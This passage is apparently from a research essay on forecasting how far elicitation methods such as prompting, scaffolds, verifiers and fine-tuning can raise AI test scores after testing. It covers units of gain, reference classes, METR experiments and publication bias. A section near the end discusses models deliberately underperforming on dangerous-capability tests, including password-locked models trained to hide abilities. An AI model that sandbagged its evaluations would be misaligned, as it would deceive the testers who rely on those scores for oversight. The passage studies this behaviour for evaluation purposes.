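2. Measure the score p* that a model trained with the same compute reaches with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

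Davidson's team ran no experiments of their own and took scores from other researchers' papers. The model needed for step 3 often did not exist, so they usually estimated a lower bound. If a small model with the enhancement beats a larger one without it, the gain must be at least the ratio of their training compute. For example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 29.9% on GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning, while PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 17.9% without doing so. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and writing out the reasoning was worth more than an eightfold increase in training compute.

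The survey covers fourteen techniques in detail and sorts them into five types. The table gives examples of each type. It lists one-time compute as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to run the enhanced model as a multiple of what the plain model uses.

| Type | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
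| Tools | WebGPT: fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1× |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one collection of language tests; about 2 on others | None | 5× to 50× |
| Prompting | Written-out reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS: an agent that explores several courses of action | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80× |
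| Choosing between answers | Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200× |
| Choosing between answers | Verifier trained on each step of a solution | About 8 over an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1× |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on programming puzzles the model wrote itself | Over 22 on a programming test | 0.04% | 1× |

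Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study, put the typical range at 5 to 30 in its summary, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute figures leave out labour. People labelled 800,000 steps of reasoning to train the verifier that judges each step. Even at five seconds a step, that would take more than a thousand hours. The technique needs very little compute, but an actor with a small staff could not have done the labelling.

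### Two calculations

Where no pair of models gave a useful bound, Davidson and colleagues assumed a log-linear relationship, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. If multiplying compute by R adds s points, an enhancement that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain of R^(g/s).

An ordinary verifier learns from whether a solution's final answer is right, and can therefore learn to approve bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Process-based verification trains it on people's judgments of each step. On a set of maths problems, the new method raised the score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times more training compute had scored 72% with an ordinary verifier, against 52% for the smaller model, so a 200-fold increase was worth 20 points. The gain is

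200^(8/20) ≈ 8

LATS, short for Language Agent Tree Search, is a scaffold that tries several actions at each stage, judges how promising each looks and goes back when one fails. Its developers tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on combining several facts. GPT-3.5 scored 71 with LATS and 32 with an older scaffold, ReAct, which is a gain of 39 points. With plain prompting, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and outside estimates put its training compute at about ten times as much. The gain is

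10^(39/15) ≈ 400

The figure of 8 is much more reliable than the 400. The 8-point gain lies inside the 20-point range between the two models used to draw the line. The 39-point gain is more than twice the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the calculation assumes that scores keep rising at the same rate up to 40 times GPT-4's compute. The 400 also depends heavily on GPT-4's 15-point lead over GPT-3.5. Had the lead been 10 points, the result would have been about 8,000, and had it been 20 points, about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because it rests on two data points.

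### Where training compute fails as a unit

Davidson and colleagues' largest figure comes from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers, using a cleaning method that kept the mathematical notation intact. On MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, the log-linear method gave a gain of 1,700 for the extra training and 1,200,000 when the model also took a majority vote over many answers. On GSM8K, the same two techniques together gave a gain of 6. In a direct comparison on MATH, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat plain PaLM with 540 billion, so the extra training gave a gain of at least 67. The part of the estimate above 67 comes from extending the log-linear line beyond the largest model. Davidson and colleagues thought some of the results were implausibly high and took them as a sign that the log-linear assumption was wrong.

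Such figures arise because the calculation divides by the benefit of extra compute. Suppose an enhancement adds 20 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the gain is 100. If the same increase in compute adds only 5 points, the gain is 10,000, though the enhancement still adds 20 points. If extra compute adds nothing, the gain is infinite. Lifland and colleagues point out that a very high value is therefore partly evidence that scaling has stopped working on that test.

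The definition fails for some agent tasks. A language model without a scaffold cannot play Minecraft, however long its training, so no amount of compute C′ exists for step 3. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead, but little data existed to do this. There may also be a limit to how far enhancements can improve a weak model, which no multiple of compute describes. Lifland's team, for example, think it practically impossible for enhancements to bring GPT-2, a model from 2019, up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming.

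The choice of comparison models can also distort the estimate. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and the enhancements look better. Davidson's team redid the calculation for written-out reasoning with scores from other models that were probably better trained. On seven tests the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2, compared with 9 or more with PaLM. Part of the drop may be due to the tests, most of which involved little maths. On an eighth test, Aqua, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used written-out reasoning. The formula therefore gave a meaningless 0.05, even though written-out reasoning had raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

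Even with sound data, the size of the gain depends on the direction of the comparison. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one, but note that one could also ask how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match a plain one. The two answers can differ greatly, as they do for PaLM on GSM8K. Without written-out reasoning, PaLM gained 8.3 points when it grew about ninefold, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. Written-out reasoning added 39 points to the largest model's score. Extending a straight line through the plain scores implies that a plain model would need about 26,000 times more compute to gain as much. In the other direction, interpolation suggests that a PaLM with about 24 billion parameters and written-out reasoning would match the plain 540-billion model, using only about 23 times less compute.

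### Whether the average can be trusted

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They reply that many uncertain estimates can still be informative together, and that experiments could identify the worst cases for researchers to correct or drop. They conclude that enhancements cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take ten to a hundred times more training compute.

The reply works for a claim about the typical case. The median barely changes whether Minerva's gain is 67 or 1,200,000, and many of the other figures are lower bounds, which tends to offset overestimates. But averaging removes only errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. Under-trained comparison models, tests on which scaling helps little, and the choice of favourable tests all push the estimates up. A prior also has to describe the upper tail, meaning the chance of an unusually large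 gain, because a decision to stop testing depends on it. The survey's least reliable numbers are in its upper tail.

Lifland's team extended the same survey and decided during the work that the compute-equivalent gain "has serious flaws". One flaw gets worse over time. For a gain of 5, it is clear enough what a model with five times the compute would be like, but for a gain of 100,000, nobody can say whether the imagined model uses the old training recipe or a better one. The team tentatively recommends working mostly with raw performance trends, which track the same model's score on the same test as new techniques come out. Headroom also refers to this quantity.

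They did estimate compute for HumanEval, a programming test, but replaced the straight line, which would eventually pass 100%, with an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0% and 100%. On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.2 to the log-odds, whatever the starting score. This suggests that log-odds are a more natural scale than points for the effect of compute as well.

### Points on a capabilities index

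Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the log-odds of a model's score on a test are

L = α × (C − D)

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which is high when its tasks are all about equally hard. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

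Under the formula, dividing a gain in log-odds by α gives a gain in capability. Unlike plain log-odds, this puts gains from different tests in the same unit. The public index measures capability on a different scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, reports that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. With Ho and colleagues' values for those models, one unit of capability equals 24 or 29 index points, depending on which of two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used.

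The conversion needs a slope, and few tests of dangerous capabilities have public scores from enough models to estimate one. CyberSecEval 2 is not among the 38 tests. If its slope were 1, the value Ho's team set for their reference test, GPT-4 Turbo's gain on it would be 3.84 units, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That would overstate how much more capable the new scaffold made GPT-4 Turbo, because the scaffold helped with one kind of task, whereas C stands for ability across all 38 tests.

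Ho's team left out results from scaffolds built for a single test, because these would misrepresent the capability of some models. That is sensible for ranking models, but it removes many of the gains that a study of headroom needs. The team also acknowledges that one number cannot describe a model fully. For example, Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images.

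### Task time horizons

The research organisation METR measures models by the length of task they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. The unit is easy to understand and suits agent tasks, on which testers can compare scaffolds. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the horizon well, with each additional unit of capability corresponding to a horizon about 40 times as long.

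*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the length of the task doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An enhancement that moved a model from 4 minutes to 15 would nearly quadruple its horizon but only slightly improve its chances on any given task.

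Nguyen and Fithian suggest instead reporting Rasch ability, the score that their statistical model estimates directly. It is on the log-odds scale and doesn't require data on how long tasks take people. When they rescaled it, the results nearly matched METR's published horizons, which suggests that METR's chart may track this ability better than it tracks human time. Time horizons also work poorly in other subjects. There is no natural way to express a gain on a medical exam in hours, and other researchers found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video questions and on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

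### Months of frontier progress

The last candidate is the time that the best new models would have needed to make the same gain without the enhancement. Medprompt raised GPT-4's score on MedQA from 81.4% to 90.2%. In September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release, o1-preview scored 96.0% with no examples in the prompt. Medprompt's gain was 0.74 in log-odds, which is 44% of the 1.70 rise from GPT-4's original score to o1-preview's. If progress was steady, Medprompt was worth about 8 months. The same calculation in percentage points gives 11 months, because percentage points understate the last part of the rise to 96%.

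Two scores are weak evidence for a trend, and another model may have passed 90% before o1-preview did. The result also depends on which version of GPT-4 ran Medprompt, which is uncertain. However, the calculation uses only scores on the test itself, so it doesn't require an estimate of training compute.

A compute-equivalent gain can also be turned into months, with more assumptions. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, and that the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. For process-based verification, with its gain of about 8:

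0.168 × ln(8) ≈ 0.35 units, and 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64 years, or about 8 months

The typical range of 5 to 30 corresponds to about 6 to 12 months by the same arithmetic. The coefficient of 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose individual coefficients range from 0.12 to 0.20. This spread and the uncertainty in the yearly pace put the value for process-based verification between about 5 and 11 months. The arithmetic also treats an improvement on maths problems as an improvement in everything.

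Another drawback of months is that the pace of progress changes. Ho and colleagues found signs of a break in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. An enhancement of 0.35 units would therefore equal a year of progress at the earlier pace but about six months at the later one. They treat the break cautiously, since their method often reported breaks in simulated data that had none. The choice of pace still affects their own figures. They describe a difference of 0.12 units as a sixth of a year, which fits the later pace, but at their headline rate it would be more than a fifth.

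### The unit for a prior

The best unit for a prior is log-odds on the test that will inform the decision. A forecaster can calculate a gain in log-odds from just two scores, and can convert log-odds back into the percentages that testers use to set thresholds. In the earlier example, the model scores 40% and a score of 60% would call for stricter safeguards, a gap of 0.81 in log-odds. The same gain would take a model from 5% to about 11%, or from 85% to about 93%. A prior in log-odds can therefore use evidence from models with very different starting scores, and it never predicts a score above 100%.

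The drawback is that differences between tests' slopes remain in the data as extra spread. Where enough models have taken a test to estimate its slope, forecasters should divide the gains by it. Otherwise they should keep the extra spread in the prior, because the new test's slope is also unknown. Log-odds do not fully remove the effect of the starting score, since the models that started lowest in the table still gained the most. Comparisons are therefore safer between models that start at the same level.

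The compute-equivalent gain is still useful where plain models of the same family have scored both above and below the enhanced model, as they did for process-based verification. Otherwise it is better to keep only the lower bound. Months are useful for explaining a forecast to people who do not know the test, and for checking the forecast. A prior that assigns a high probability to several years of hidden progress from a single prompt is probably wrong, and the error is easier to notice in months than in log-odds.

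## Which past cases resemble the model under test?

Log-odds put a gain on school arithmetic and a gain on a security test on the same scale, but they may not both belong in a forecast for a new model. Suppose a company has just trained a reasoning model, one that writes out its working before it answers, and is testing it on security tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's rise on CyberSecEval 2 involved similar tasks but a much older kind of model. The medical exam results for o1-preview involved a more similar model but very different tasks. A forecaster who relies on GPT-4 Turbo will expect a large gain, and one who relies on o1-preview will expect almost none.

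### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed most English people but helped most people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but they support opposite conclusions about whether an English patient with tuberculosis should move there. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class. He recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

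Reichenbach's two requirements conflict. The narrowest class for the reasoning model would contain recent reasoning models that testers had tried on the same security tasks with the same budget. This class may be empty. If it is, the forecaster has to drop one of these conditions, but the rule doesn't specify which, so it can't settle the choice between a class that matches the tasks and one that matches the model.

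Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises in some form for every account of probability that gives useful guidance, whether it treats probabilities as frequencies or as degrees of belief. He thinks one part of the problem goes away if we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. The chance that headroom exceeds 20 points, given what happened to earlier security agents, is one number, the chance given what happened to earlier reasoning models is another, and neither is "the" probability. The practical part remains, because a tester still has to choose which condition to act on.

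A common complaint is that if no reference class is uniquely right, people can pick the one that suits them. A developer who wants to release a model can cite exams on which reasoning models gained nothing from better prompts, while a critic can cite GPT-4 Turbo. Both can quote accurate figures and still fail to persuade each other.

The usual reply is that forecasters can write down several reference classes, and the weight each will get, before they see any results. Scientists call this pre-registration. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, pre-registered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the choice of scaffold when tested on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The results went the other way, and Starace had to report that the prediction had failed. A forecaster who chose a class after seeing the data could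 avoid reporting such a failure.

A fixed statistical rule can also leave less to human judgment. A blog post from the University of Kent describes a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to choose between reference classes with Akaike's information criterion, a score that rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. The post's author says they know little about the details but likes that such a rule would at least be consistent. But the rule needs enough cases to measure the fit. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* makes the related point that the problem is easier for systems that predict many individual probabilities at once, though it remains unsolved for a single case. Headroom forecasters have a few dozen cases at most, so they have to rely on judgment about which features of a case matter.

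### How much had people already tried?

The clearest evidence on one of those features comes from an experiment METR published in March 2024, which measured the effect of successive rounds of elicitation on one model, GPT-4. METR collected 195 tasks in 12 families, such as building a simple web server, fixing a faulty machine and making rough numerical estimates without internet access. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on a task, which METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had levelled off by that point.

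The GPT-4 base model, which had finished its main training but had not yet been trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold that could run commands. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. METR puts the rise at 26 points, comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

METR then tried to improve the agent by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and by rewriting the prompts. In the last version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained by METR on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. This agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks.

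In log-odds, OpenAI's training added 2.10 and METR's work on the scaffold added 0.36. The scaffold gain was not statistically significant, and each of the two scores it compares had a margin of error of 6 points. If those errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0 to 16 points. The real range is probably narrower because the agents attempted the same tasks. METR tentatively concluded that an agent's capability is hard to raise dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned the model to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

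METR gave reasons its figures could be too high. It chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and it kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of their tasks. A test with a wider range of difficulty might show smaller differences. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% may understate what that model could do.

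Other limitations point the opposite way. The tasks did not specifically test dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI may have done less to bring out, and that would leave easier gains for others to find. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, while someone with the model's weights could do more. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

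The choice of class should reflect how much elicitation the first score already includes, because the expected gain depends on it. Some of OpenAI's 26 points came before GPT-4 went on sale, so they are not all gains after release. The 26 points belong in a class for testers who examine an unfinished model. For someone testing a finished product with a competent scaffold, METR's 8 points are the better guide.

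But evaluators can't assume that a scaffold is competent. METR also ran the same GPT-4 model with two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple scaffold.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the point again on newer models. Many people suspected that Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, would beat METR's general-purpose ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data, so neither scaffold was clearly better. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

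Effort after the first score matters too. If no one makes further attempts after a low first score, there is no gain to record. Pimpale and colleagues suspected that this explained the small gap on Cybench. Each entry should therefore give the staff time spent before and after the first score, though few sources report either. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time horizon study and did lighter work on the rest, which is about as precise as public reports get.

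### Which skill does the test measure?

A large share of the documented cases involve chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared it with asking for an immediate answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with written-out reasoning and 56.1% without.

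Sprague's team then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and saw the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

A class made up of maths results would therefore overstate the headroom on a test of factual knowledge. It could also understate headroom elsewhere. Sprague and colleagues found that a model did better still on maths and logic problems when it wrote a formal plan and handed it to a separate program to solve, a gain that someone counting only the gains from prompting would have missed. Security work requires many steps and precise manipulation of code, so its headroom is probably closer to that of maths than to that of general knowledge, but this is a judgment and no one in the record has measured it.

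### How recent is the model?

Most of the models that Sprague's team tested had to be prompted to reason. Newer models reason by default, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that an explicit instruction to reason may even interfere with how they normally work.

*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several generations of models on the same 980 practice questions for a three-level qualification in investment analysis. GPT-4's score rose from 73.3% to 80.9% on Level I and from 55.7% to 69.9% on Level II when it was told to think step by step. With the same instruction, GPT-5's score rose from 96.1% to 96.7% on Level I and fell from 94.3% to 92.6% on Level II.

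GPT-5 had almost no room to improve on those two levels, so they cannot show whether prompting has stopped helping. The multiple-choice part of Level III is more informative. Six reasoning models scored between 73.5% and 84.1% on it without the instruction. Their median gain from adding the instruction was less than half a point, whereas GPT-4 had gained about 6 points. These results come from a small number of questions, but they suggest that the gains have shrunk for reasons other than a lack of room to improve.

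On the written answers in Level III, by contrast, three of the six models gained more than 5 points, and Grok 4 gained 9. Patel's team warns that some of this gain may not be real, because another AI model marked the answers and such markers tend to favour longer ones.

Some individual models also gain far more than the average. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow online discussions, found an average gain of 2.4 points from chain-of-thought prompting across 18 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 8.3, while several others got worse. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of a spatial reasoning test. At the hardest level, most of the open-weight models lost 14 to 27 points when asked to reason, apparently because the reasoning used up space they needed to answer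 in the required format. A forecaster who switched to a reference class of recent models would be right to lower the median, but would have less reason to rule out a gain of 30 points.

Gains from scaffolds do not clearly shrink as models get stronger. Starace ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, and each attempted 139 questions three times. At the harder of the two levels, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The model's developer appeared to matter more than its strength.

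There are several reasons to treat the 28 points with care. Starace excluded runs that a software fault had spoiled, and counting them as failures reduces the gap for Opus 4.7 to 14 points. One of the scaffolds had different tools from the other two. To save money, Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, which a serious tester would leave on. The gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds is also larger than the shortfall for a tester who started with the middle one.

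### Who is trying, for how long, and how far can the score rise?

A past case resembles the present one only if the people who achieved the gain had resources similar to those of the people the tester is worried about. These resources include money for computing, though METR's results suggest that spending more on it does little once an agent's score has levelled off. They also include access to the model and to data. Majority voting on PaLM's answers required only the ability to ask the same question 40 times, whereas training a verifier required labelled data and a way to fine-tune the model. A class of past cases meant to represent amateurs should leave out the verifier, however little computing it used.

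Elapsed time is harder to match. METR's four scaffolds roughly followed its own progress over about a year, so its 8 points are a crude estimate of what one small group could add in that time. Side-by-side comparisons involve no elapsed time, so they support a twelve-month forecast only if testers start with the weaker method and outsiders reach the stronger one within the year.

A model's starting score matters even after gains are converted to log-odds. If a model already scores 96% on a test, a few ambiguous questions can hide any further gain. If a test is far too hard, a real improvement will not change the score because the model still fails every question. Cases that started between about 10% and 80% are the most useful for estimating headroom on a new test in the same range.

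### Did the gain reveal an old ability or teach a new one?

A better prompt can only bring out what the model could already do. Fine-tuning might do that or teach the model something new, so a forecaster has to decide whether both kinds of gain belong in the same reference class.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes gains in capability from gains in efficiency. It defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems the model would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if it adds a problem to this set, but only improves efficiency if it makes the model solve problems already in the set more often.

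Researchers disagree about which of these happens in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the original models could already produce the reasoning of the trained models, whose range often narrowed as training went on. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, training raised the score of Qwen3-14B, an open model, by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts.

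*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the opposite result. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each, and after training it solved all of them. If the first figure covers the full set of 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000. The model may still have had the ability, but no realistic tester would have found it by making more attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports a less extreme case, an agent that answers questions by searching for information. After training, its best of two attempts was better than the original model's best of 16.

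Both results can be true, since the outcome depends on the training method and the task. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, defends the view that post-training mostly brings out what is already in the model. It compares post-training to Formula 1, where teams improve a car a great deal during the season without replacing the chassis or engine. It accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, and says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

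A dangerous skill poses the same risk whether the model learned it in its original training or later. The skill's origin matters to a risk estimate because it affects how much effort is needed to obtain the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* found that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out an existing ability, and that doing so takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level.

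Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure that information. A model learns from n examples one at a time. Before each one, the researchers record ℓ, the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's current prediction. The better the model predicts the answer, the fewer bits it takes. They add up these costs and subtract what the finished model would need for n new examples:

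EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here L is the finished model's average loss on new examples, and EDL (excess description length) is the amount of useful information the model has absorbed.

As a made-up example, suppose two models both start at 1 bit per answer and finish at 0.1 after 100 examples. One drops to 0.1 right after the first example, so its total is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 0.9 bits. The other improves steadily, so its total is about 55 bits and its EDL about 45. The models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably knew the skill already and the second had to learn it.

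Donoway and colleagues point out that this matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to reach a model's hidden ability, while the barrier to teaching it a new one is higher and more predictable. Forecasters could therefore put sudden gains that took little training in the class for every kind of actor, and gains that needed a lot of training in a class for actors who have the data and can fine-tune the model. Public data on maths and programming is plentiful, so where data on a dangerous skill is scarce, gains from teaching a model maths will probably exaggerate what such an actor could achieve. The measure requires someone to do the fine-tuning first, so it cannot classify a gain that nobody has yet found.

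### Two classes for the same model

The model in the earlier example scores 40% on a test where 60% would call for stricter safeguards, so it would have to gain 0.81 in log-odds to reach that threshold. If Anthropic made the model and the testers ran it as an agent in their own general-purpose scaffold, they would want to know how much switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, might add.

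One class of past cases comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, compares Claude Code with the team's standard scaffold on four Claude models.

| Model | Standard scaffold (%) | Claude Code (%) | Gain in log-odds |
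|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | About 41 | 0 (a loss) |

The median gain is 0.66, which would take the new model from 40% to about 56%. One of the four gains is larger than 0.81. (The team later corrected its marking, and Opus 4.5's 78% became 95%. That rise does not count, because a change in the marking is not elicitation.)

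The other class comes from METR's comparisons of its own scaffolds with those of the developers. METR found no significant gain in its recent comparisons, which used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and no major improvement in earlier experiments with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If we treat all five gains as roughly zero, the median forecast for the new model stays at 40%, and none of the cases reaches the threshold.

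Both classes are defensible, since both consist of recent models doing long tasks, involve a switch to the developer's scaffold, and include Opus 4.5. The difference between them probably comes from the starting scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team suspects that its detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have held back a stronger one, or that Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code. METR ran Opus 4.5 in a very simple loop, which may have hindered the model less.

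The testers should therefore ask which of the two starting scaffolds theirs resembles. If they cannot tell, they could give each class half the weight. The median gain is then zero, because a gain of zero has more than half of the probability, but the chance of reaching 60% is one in eight. Reporting only the median would hide that chance, which is the most important part of the forecast. The testers could also run Claude Code, which would settle this particular question with much less effort than debating it.

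### Models that underperform on purpose

In all the cases in the record, as far as anyone knows, the model was trying to do well and the shortfall came from the people testing it. A model that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous capabilities would belong to a different class, of which the record has no natural examples.

Ordinary remedies, such as repeated attempts, also help when a model underperforms unintentionally, but they might not when it does so deliberately. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is about 11%, whereas a model that has decided to fail will fail all ten. Such a model could hide all of its ability, or score just below the threshold it expected the testers to use.

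In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) created artificial cases by training language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then used them to compare elicitation techniques. Such experiments can show which techniques uncover an ability that a model was trained to hide, but not how often models hide abilities without such training. The size of the gap between measured and actual ability also depends on what the researchers chose to hide.

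A forecast has to account separately for the chance that a model is deliberately hiding an ability. Suppose an estimate based on past cases is that a model has a 5% chance of being able to cross a threshold, and testers think there is a 2% chance that it is deliberately hiding an ability above that threshold. The combined probability is 0.98 × 5% + 2%, or about 6.9%. If testers put the chance of hiding at 10%, the total is 14.5%, and most of it comes from their estimate of hiding, which can't be derived from past gains. Evidence for that estimate has to come from examining the model itself, for instance by checking whether its score changes when it has reason to think that nobody is testing it.

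## How does selective reporting distort the record?

However carefully forecasters choose a class of past cases, they can include only gains that somebody reported. A researcher whose prompt raises a score by 30 points writes a paper about it, while one whose prompt does nothing usually doesn't. Statisticians call the resulting surplus of published successes publication bias. Survivorship bias is the related mistake of generalising from only the cases that remain, such as judging how companies fare from those that have not gone bankrupt. Some selection effects make headroom look larger than it is and others make it look smaller, so no single discount can correct for all of them.

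### Filters that make gains look too large

An invented example shows what happens when failed techniques go unpublished. It measures gains as multiples of training compute, a unit whose flaws don't matter here. Suppose researchers try a thousand techniques, and the base-10 logarithms of the true gains are normally distributed with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4. The typical technique is then worth about 1.6 times the training compute (10^0.2), and nearly a third make the model worse. Researchers publish only gains with a logarithm above 0.5, a factor of about 3.2.

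That cut-off lies 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, so about 23% of the techniques appear in print. Their average is

0.2 + 0.4 × φ(0.75) / (1 − Φ(0.75)) = 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.301 / 0.227 ≈ 0.73

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it. A reader of the published papers would conclude that a typical technique is worth 10^0.73, or about 5.4 times the training compute, though every paper is accurate. The published gains also have a standard deviation of only 0.19 instead of 0.4, so techniques look more alike than they are.

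Researchers also choose which tests to report, and Lifland and colleagues warn that papers show a method on the tasks and settings where it does best. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from OpenAI's InstructGPT training at over 3,900 on following instructions and over 130 on some language tests, but found no gain on many others. Lifland's team tried to correct for selective reporting by sorting the tests they cared about into five kinds and multiplying each gain by the share of kinds it helped with. WebGPT, a model that learned to use a web browser, had a gain of about 20 on answering questions, which they cut to 8 because they counted it as useful for two of the five kinds. They describe these adjustments as ad hoc.

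A weak baseline has a similar effect because it makes any score look like a larger gain. For instance, the under-trained PaLM made written-out reasoning look more valuable than it was.

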